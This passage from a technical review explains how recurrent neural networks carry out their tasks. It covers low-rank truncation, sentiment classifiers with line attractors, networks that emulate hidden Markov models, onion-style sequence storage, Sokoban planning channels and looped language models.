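The strongest modes are clearly insufficient in these networks. It doesn't follow that the task needs 224 modes, and the clamping experiment gives a reason to doubt it. Let V be the 512 by 15 matrix whose columns are the first 15 principal components. Clamping all the other components replaces the activity r with VVᵀr plus a constant, so the clamped network obeys

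r(t) = f(WVVᵀr(t−1) + Bu(t) + b′)

where b′ is the bias with the constant's contribution added. The new recurrent weights, WVVᵀ, have rank 15 at most. This is a low-rank network with M = WV and N = Vᵀ, and it earned over 99% of the reward at the training speeds. By the same argument, a network with a rank somewhere above 35 can handle the unfamiliar speeds.

| Performance | Principal components kept | Strongest modes kept |
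|---|---|---|
| Location tracked, less reward | 4 | 5 |
| Over 99% of reward at training speeds | 15 | At least 224 |
| Accurate performance at unfamiliar speeds | More than 35 | More than 128 |

The counts differ because truncation, as in Valente and colleagues' comparison, ranks modes by strength and not by how much they contribute to the activity. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch, in which networks have strong low-rank structure in their weights but high-dimensional activity.

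In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in 100-unit networks. When they kept only the strongest modes, a network for context-dependent decisions needed 88 of them and one that generated sine waves needed 86. Adding a mode could make performance worse. In one decision network, going from 60 modes to 61 slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, which sent trajectories for one choice to the endpoint for the other.

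Krause and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the weights that most affect the states a network visits. For each sampled state, they identified the direction whose removal from the output of W would change the next step most. Since removing a direction a changes the recurrent input by a(aᵀWr), this is the direction of Wr. Combining these directions across states gives a ranked set, which they call operative dimensions. On average, 15 of them restored performance on the decision task and 29 on the sine-wave task.

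They counted performance as restored when the error was at most four times that of the full network, which is a looser standard than 99% of the reward. The result also depends on which states the analyst samples. Operative dimensions from random states worked much worse, and a replacement built only from states at familiar speeds might fail at new speeds.

#### Learned changes and random starting weights

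Truncating the whole matrix also damages the random weights that the network had before training. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2020) separated these initial weights, W₀, from the learned change, ΔW, by writing the trained weights as W = W₀ + ΔW. The study trained 256-unit networks on the flip-flop task, context-dependent decision-making and the comparison of two pulses. With W₀ intact, ΔW could be reduced to between 2 and 10 modes while the error stayed low.

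The same was true of a larger gated network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Ten modes of ΔW were enough, whereas truncating the whole weight matrices meant keeping more than half of their 256 modes. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) also reports that weight changes had few components in a network adapting to a disturbed reaching task.

The random weights W₀ still matter because the learned change is fitted to them. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀, which preserves its overall statistics, performance fell sharply unless W₀ was very weak. In a linear network, the first change that gradient descent makes is a rank-one matrix connecting the input to the output. The existing random weights shape the matrix's two patterns and then amplify its effect. If the entries of W₀ have standard deviation g/√D, learning is faster by a factor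 of about 1/(1 − g²)², or 2.4 at g = 0.6. Shuffling W₀ removes the amplification, so the output reaches only about 41% of its target.

Hawes and Nolan truncated W, so they removed parts of W₀ together with learned structure. Truncating only ΔW would show whether training built the error correction from scratch or adapted to random connections that were already there.

### Weights that show only when a network learns

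Some structure in the weights has no effect on a network's current output. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak) identifies this structure for rank-one networks with one input and one output. In the linear network described earlier, the activity is r = aB + bM, and the output is a weighted sum wr. Four products determine the output for any input. NB and NM govern how a and b change, and wB and wM govern how a and b contribute to the output. If these products are fixed, the output does not depend on the lengths of the four weight vectors, the product of B with M or the product of N with w.

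Recording every unit while the input is known could reveal B and the angle between B and M, because the activity consists of these two patterns. It could not reveal the length of M, because doubling M and halving N changes neither the recurrent connections nor the activity of any unit. It also could not reveal the part of N at right angles to both B and M, which Valente and colleagues removed before comparing weights.

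Learning can make the hidden part of N visible. Suppose two networks are identical except that N in the second has an extra component orthogonal to B, M and w. Every unit initially behaves the same in both networks. The error depends on M partly through NM, so gradient descent moves M along N. After one learning step, M in the second network contains some of the extra component, which then appears in the activity.

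The networks also learn at different speeds. NM changes in response to its own gradient at a rate proportional to |M|² + |N|². If |M| and |N| are both 1 in the first network and the extra part raises |N| to 2 in the second, the sum is 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the same gradient changes NM 2.5 times as fast in the second.

Ger and Barak built two linear networks that gave the same output, even with noise added to the input. When they trained both to smooth a noisy signal, only one network's progress stalled for a while. Comparing how networks learn can therefore distinguish some of the weight solutions that produce the same behaviour.

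In nonlinear networks, the lengths of B and M and their product influence the output by affecting how strongly the units saturate. The lengths of N and w and their product still do not affect the output, and these three hidden quantities can store a record of past training. In simulations of the reduced equations, Ger and Barak started ten pairs of networks from identical weights. They trained one of each pair on a flip-flop task and the other on adding up a stimulus, then both on the same third task. A classifier could identify a network's first task from the hidden quantities. With a little noise added, it could no longer do so from the quantities that determine the output.

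The theory covers rank-one networks without a full-rank random part, and its nonlinear version assumes a very large network with Gaussian weights. It does not yet apply to networks like Hawes and Nolan's.

### When a low-rank network is enough

Low-rank networks perform many decision and timing tasks well, and they sometimes generalise better than unconstrained ones. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, trained both kinds to produce time intervals. In one task, the strength of a constant input set the length of the interval, and rank two was enough. Both kinds handled input strengths between the four used in training. Beyond that range, only the low-rank networks kept producing longer intervals as the input grew, while the unconstrained networks stopped producing the required ramp.

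A second task required measuring the interval between two pulses and reproducing it after a delay. Rank-three networks could do this, but neither kind of network could reproduce intervals much longer than the longest in its training. When a constant input also indicated whether to expect short or long intervals, new levels of that input extended the range of the low-rank networks. The input changed how fast the activity moved along a curved surface but barely changed the surface's shape. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* reports that rank-three networks extrapolated even better when a second, smaller network could adjust their dynamics.

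These results seem to conflict with Hawes and Nolan's finding that generalisation needs high rank because the two studies made different comparisons. Beiran and colleagues limited the rank during training, so learning had to fit the whole computation into two or three modes, whereas Hawes and Nolan deleted modes that a trained network had come to rely on. In the simple model above, error correction needs only one extra variable, and large low-rank networks can in principle approximate any system with a few latent variables.

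Low-dimensional constraints have also helped in other studies. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a recurrent network generalised to unseen dynamical systems only when its activity passed through a bottleneck layer. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023), Tumma, Lechner and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert players of video games. Low-rank networks often matched or beat higher-rank ones when conditions changed, though the best networks tended to have high rank under the original conditions. Tumma and colleagues argue that such games depend mostly on recent events, so a low-rank network's shorter memory can be an advantage.

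Truncation does more damage when a task requires long memory. *Parameter Compression of Recurrent Neural Networks and Degradation of Short-term Memory* (2016) reports about a sixfold reduction in the rank of a network that read handwritten digits line by line, but warns that such a reduction may be impossible when a task requires remembering inputs for a long time. An integrator whose self-connection falls from 1 to 0.99 loses 63% of its contents in 100 steps. A flip-flop is less affected because its attractors remove small errors.

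Tasks with discrete answers may tolerate truncation better than tasks that require a precise continuous value. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division. It needed only 32 of its 256 recurrent modes for perfect accuracy, and those modes contained 89.4% of the sum of the singular values. However, retaining a high percentage does not guarantee accuracy. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that a different type of model performed at chance after a truncation that kept about 88% of the weights' squared size.

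External cues also reduce the need for precise internal dynamics, which would explain why the truncated agents did well on cued trials. More inputs and outputs increase that need. When Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once, the number of operative dimensions rose with the number of waves.

The timing networks show that continuous outputs alone do not require high rank. Path integration is harder in one respect, because the speed changes at every step and each error carries over into later estimates. Training rank-limited agents on Hawes and Nolan's track, then testing them at half and double speed, would show whether the task requires high rank or unconstrained training merely tends to produce it.

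## Recurrent networks trained on language, planning and prediction

A sentiment classifier reads a review one word at a time and decides at the end whether the review is positive or negative. Like an agent tracking its position, it has to keep a running total. Small errors in the total matter little, because the decision depends only on the total's sign. The best-known success of latent dynamics in interpreting a network built for machine learning was on this task.

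### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Three of the four kinds had gates, which control how much of its old value each unit keeps at each step. Time in such networks moves in steps, one per word:

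r(t+1) = F(r(t), u(t))

Here u is a vector representing the current word. In discrete time, a direction of activity that holds its value has an eigenvalue of 1, instead of 0 as in continuous time.

In a gated network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance. Fixed-point analysis identified about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. An average review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the slowest direction retains 84% of the first word's effect and the next two retain 17%. The effect fades much sooner along nearly all the other directions.

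Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words hardly moved it. The left eigenvector of the slowest direction determines how far each word moves the state in the long run, as the selection vector did in the context-dependent decision network. Nearly all the networks had this arrangement.

This simplicity is partly due to the task, which depends little on word order. A classifier that ignored word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the gated network. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks. The linearised dynamics had an error of about 10% per step, which accumulated over a review, so the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch, however, was only about 3% worse than the gated network. Linear dynamics are therefore nearly enough for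 the task, although linearising the trained network does not produce a good linear model.

Word order affects sentiment in phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network still had a line attractor. According to a later summary by some of the same researchers, a modifier word moves the network's state into an additional subspace, which changes how the network processes the words that follow.

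### How the classes set the dimension

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that a network that sorts news into three topics keeps two running totals of evidence rather than three. The output layer turns the class scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores, so (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2) give the same probabilities. Evidence for each class therefore moves the state in its own direction, and the three directions can be written as (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). These sum to zero, so they lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

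The states of the trained networks filled an approximately equilateral triangle in such a plane, with one class at each corner. With four news topics, the states formed a tetrahedron. For artificial text with N classes, up to ten, N − 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance.

Relations between the classes change the number of dimensions the network needs. Ratings from one to five stars would need four dimensions if the five classes were unrelated, but two dimensions accounted for more than 98% of the variance. One roughly corresponded to how positive a word was and the other to how strong it was. The word "horrible" therefore had a different effect from several repetitions of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When a text could carry two emotion labels independently, the states filled a square, because the network had to make two separate decisions. For N independent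 labels, the shape is an N-dimensional cube.

Aitken and colleagues predicted these dimensions by counting how often each word appeared in each class and applying the singular value decomposition to the table of counts. The number of large components matched the dimension of the network's states. This match is stronger evidence than a good fit to activity, because the prediction comes from the training data alone. However, a strong penalty on large weights reduced the dimension, and the emotion data matched the artificial version only after the researchers balanced the number of examples per class.

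### Random jumps between hidden states

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that must produce random behaviour, whereas text classifiers accumulate information from their input. The networks emulate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest target model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step, so a state lasted 20 steps on average. One state nearly always emitted the first of three symbols, and the other nearly always emitted the third.

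The network's only input was fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Training compared batches of its output sequences with batches from the target model and rewarded similar distributions, so the network did not have to reproduce any particular sequence. The networks that Torre and colleagues examined most closely had 150 rectified linear units and 100 noise inputs.

The trained networks had a single fixed point when the noise was off. With noise on, the state travelled around a loop in one direction. The loop had two slow regions, one for each hidden state, and its radius grew with the variance of the noise. A more obvious solution would have had one attractor for each hidden state, with noise moving the network between them, as in the four-well networks described earlier.

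Noise determined how long the state stayed in each slow region. The state then entered a "kick-zone", where small pushes could grow, and from there moved almost deterministically to the other slow region. Two groups of three units triggered these jumps. They were silent in the slow regions because their pre-activations were well below zero, but near the kick-zone their pre-activations approached zero, so a small fluctuation could switch them on. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lifts a pre-activation of −2 above zero about 0.003% of the time, but lifts one of −0.5 above zero 16% of the time.

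Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulated the noise and drove these "kick neurons". Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise to the population that drove them, trapped the state in its slow region. Doubling either made the state overshoot the next region. The same changes to control units did not disrupt the switching. As in Hawes and Nolan's agent, a few units had a large influence, and a plot of the leading principal components would not have revealed them.

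Networks trained on more complex models reused this mechanism. When every hidden state could lead to every other, the network developed several loops, each linking two slow regions. For chains of up to five states, the network kept a single loop and represented the intermediate states by how it mapped position on that loop to outputs.

Torre and colleagues describe the switching as nearly periodic, so the imitation may not be faithful. In the two-state target, the time spent in a state has a standard deviation of 19.5 steps, almost as large as its mean. A regular oscillation could match the mean but vary too little. Three of the study's four measures of success would miss this, because they cover only symbol frequencies, successive pairs of symbols and how often the output changes. The fourth compares whole sequences and might detect it. Comparing the distributions of time spent in a state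 would settle the question.

### When a network copies the source of its input

When a network learns to predict a signal, its activity often comes to resemble the system that produced the signal. In *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics*, O’Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026) combine existing theorems into conditions that guarantee this. Their "embedding" is a smooth one-to-one map, with a smooth inverse, from the source's states to the network's states. It is unrelated to the embedding map that gives each unit's drive.

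The network must be contracting, which means that under the same input, the distance between any two of its states shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 at every step. It then forgets its starting state, and its activity becomes a function of the source's state. For example, suppose a source rotates by one radian per step and the network receives only cos θ. The signal alone cannot identify the angle, since θ and −θ give the same value. Now let two units follow

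r₁(t+1) = cos θ(t)

r₂(t+1) = 0.5 r₂(t) + cos θ(t)

After the initial transient fades, the first unit lags the signal by 57 degrees and the second by 87 degrees. Together they trace an ellipse on which each phase of the signal has its own point.

Smoothness requires a second condition. The network's activity depends on past inputs, and two source states that are close now may have been further apart in the past. If their separation grows by at most a factor κ for each step back in time, the map is smooth as long as ρκ < 1, because the influence of past inputs fades faster than the histories diverge. A steady rotation has κ = 1, so any contracting network meets this condition. A chaotic source can shrink distances in some directions to a tenth at each step, which gives κ = 10 and requires ρ < 0.1.

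The map must also be one-to-one. If the source has d dimensions, more than 2d units are enough to ensure this for almost all networks and input signals that meet the other conditions. Three units are therefore enough for one rhythm, and five for two independent rhythms.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella cite an experiment in which gated networks learned to predict one variable of the chaotic Rössler system. In 94% of the successfully trained networks, the activity had the correct arrangement of loops, although the theorems do not guarantee this.

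The result also rules out much of what earlier sections described. A contracting network cannot have a line attractor, and it cannot store a bit, because its two memory states would converge under the same input. It can copy a rotating source only while that source drives it. If the input becomes constant, the network settles at a single fixed point. A ring in recorded activity therefore does not show that the recurrent connections generate the rotation.

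### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In the examples so far, the relevant variables could be read from the activity with weighted sums or seen in a few principal components. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where neither method worked in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Their gated networks received up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeated them.

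A linear scheme would give each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and stored later symbols at smaller magnitudes. Suppose symbol A is the direction (1, 0), symbol B is (0, 1), and the second position has a tenth of the strength of the first. The four possible pairs are then:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
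| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The first symbol can be read from whichever coordinate is larger. The four states lie along a straight line, and their second symbols alternate A, B, A, B in the order of the table, so no weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. The network solves this by reading the strongest symbol, receiving it back as input and subtracting it, which leaves the next symbol as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call these states "onion representations".

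They tested each scheme by altering part of the stored state and checking whether the network then repeated the sequence with the matching change. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each neighbouring pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
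| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have its own direction in a network of 64 units. In networks of that size, linear decoders failed, as did feedforward decoders designed to read the whole sequence at once. Only decoders that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. The embedding, from symbols to activity, is roughly a weighted sum, and the encoding, from activity back to symbols, is nonlinear. A low-rank network has the reverse arrangement, with a linear encoding and a nonlinear embedding.

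A successful intervention does not prove that a network uses the scheme behind it, as the bottom rows show. In the largest networks, the linear and magnitude-based interventions both worked, although the gates showed that these networks stored symbols in separate groups of units. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaling in their magnitude-based intervention was flexible enough to imitate this pattern. They also acknowledge that the magnitude scheme suits reading a sequence in order and could not serve as a general memory, so it may be rare in networks trained on harder tasks.

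### Plans spread across a board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning play it well without being given a model of the game. The agents in the next two studies have three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, and the network applies the same local weights, or kernels, at every square. The layers run three times before each move.

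Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear decoders on the 32 numbers at each square. The decoders predicted whether and in which direction a box would later leave that square, and how the agent would next enter it. Together the predictions formed a plan for the whole board, which became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

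They tested whether the agent used this plan by adding the decoders' directions to the activity at chosen squares to make the agent take a longer route than usual. This worked in 90% to 99% of trials for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box. With random decoders, it worked in at most 34% of trials.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained a similar agent through its channels and weights. Of its 96 channels, 59 carried the plan directly. A high value in a "right" channel at a square meant that a box or the agent would move right from there. Erasing the stored values of these 59 channels at each step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not only due to the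 number of channels erased.

To build a plan, one kernel extends a path forward from a box one square at a time, and another extends a path backward from a target. Weaker kernels make turns. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a path until the network drops it. If two routes remain, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. Removing the inhibitory weights between two directions left both routes active.

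The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded over longer distances. As predicted from this account of its planning, multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

Intervening on the agent-movement channels also worked better than intervening along a decoder's direction, changing the next move as intended in 53.2% of cases compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this difference to decoders giving weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. The motion decoder in Langdon and Engel's decision network had the same weakness.

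A few latent variables could not replace this description, because the plan includes a direction for every square on a path, so the number of variables grows with the board. The recurrent weights do not have low rank either, since moving activity one square to the right along a row of ten squares takes a matrix of rank nine. The network is understandable because the same small rule applies everywhere on the board, although 21 channels had no clear interpretation.

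Planning also continues from one move to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares larger Sokoban networks of different depths. A four-layer network began with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and solved almost as many levels.

### Recurrent language models

Most current language models are transformers, which process each piece of text, or token, through a stack of layers and use earlier tokens directly. Two newer designs are recurrent. State-space models such as Mamba compress the text so far into a fixed-size state, which they update at every token. Looped transformers pass the text through the same layers several times, so they are recurrent in depth. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that interpretability research has concentrated on ordinary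 transformers.

Researchers have made more progress in locating information in Mamba than in explaining its dynamics. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) looks for intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" when a model must work out which country borders the state that contains the Space Needle. Reading these concepts from Mamba-2's recurrent state worked better on every group of tests than reading them from the activity passed between layers. This shows where a concept is available, but not how it got into the state or whether the model uses it.

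*Motif-Mamba* (2026) builds latent variables into Mamba by adding a low-rank recurrent pathway. These variables are weighted sums of the state, as in a low-rank network, but the rest of the state also has memory, and its components generally decay at different rates. The latent variables therefore need not be closed, by the test described earlier. The state can be recovered from the histories of the latent variables and the input, but the present values of the latent variables may not be enough to recover it.

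Looped transformers suit fixed-point analysis better, because the text stays the same while the state changes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many of these models settle into a cycle in which the state passes through the same series of values on every loop. Each loop repeats the stages of processing that an ordinary model goes through once. Models that did not settle also failed when run for more loops than in training, which is preliminary evidence that stability matters for using extra computation.

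Tokens in the same text can take different numbers of loops to settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per loop. In the Huginn model, later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it needed was only 0.14.

For some inputs, the state never settles. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped model that kept oscillating within a small region. An eigenvalue of −1.2, for example, makes a displacement from the fixed point change sign and grow by 20% on every loop. Damping can stop this without moving the fixed point, by moving the state only part of the way to its new value. If the state moves halfway, the eigenvalue becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1, and the displacement shrinks to a tenth of its size on every loop.

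Training the same architecture from different starting weights can also lead to different dynamics. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026), some networks lost their fixed point when it collided with another fixed point, while in others it gave way to rotation. A measure of rotation taken at rest could not separate the two groups because its range in the first (0.067 to 0.140) overlapped with its range in the second (0.098 to 0.190). Telling them apart required following the eigenvalues as conditions changed.

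*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that such an orbit could be part of the computation or just a slowly fading remnant after the rest of the state has settled. Damping could help distinguish the two, since it suppresses the oscillation but keeps the fixed points. If a model's answers are equally good with damping, the oscillation was not necessary for them.

### What made the easy cases easy

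The tasks differ most in how much a network has to remember, and in what makes that amount grow.

| Task | What the network must carry | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | One running total | Nothing |
| One of N unrelated topics | N − 1 differences between totals | Number of topics |
| Predicting a mixture of d rhythms | d phases | Number of rhythms |
| Repeating a sequence | Every symbol and its position | Length |
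| Sokoban | A direction for each square on a path | Size of the board |
| Learning which symbol follows each run of k binary symbols | Counts for 2^k possible runs | Exponentially with k |

The last row comes from *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which proves a lower bound for any recurrent model with limited numerical precision. If the model has to learn a random sequence's probabilities while reading it, the size of its state must grow at least in proportion to 2^k for it to make the best predictions. For k = 10 there are 1,024 possible runs. Torre and colleagues' networks didn't need such a large state because the probabilities were fixed during training, so the networks' weights could store them.

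The text classifiers had a further advantage because a word such as "excellent" has nearly the same effect wherever it appears, so the network can add up the words' contributions without storing the words. A network that repeats a sequence has to store the words in order. A language model has to do some of both, and nobody can list in advance all the quantities that a good one has to track.

A small network can also be harder to interpret than a large one that does the same task. Networks of 64 and 1,024 units were trained on the same repeat task, but only the larger ones had enough units to give each position its own subspace.
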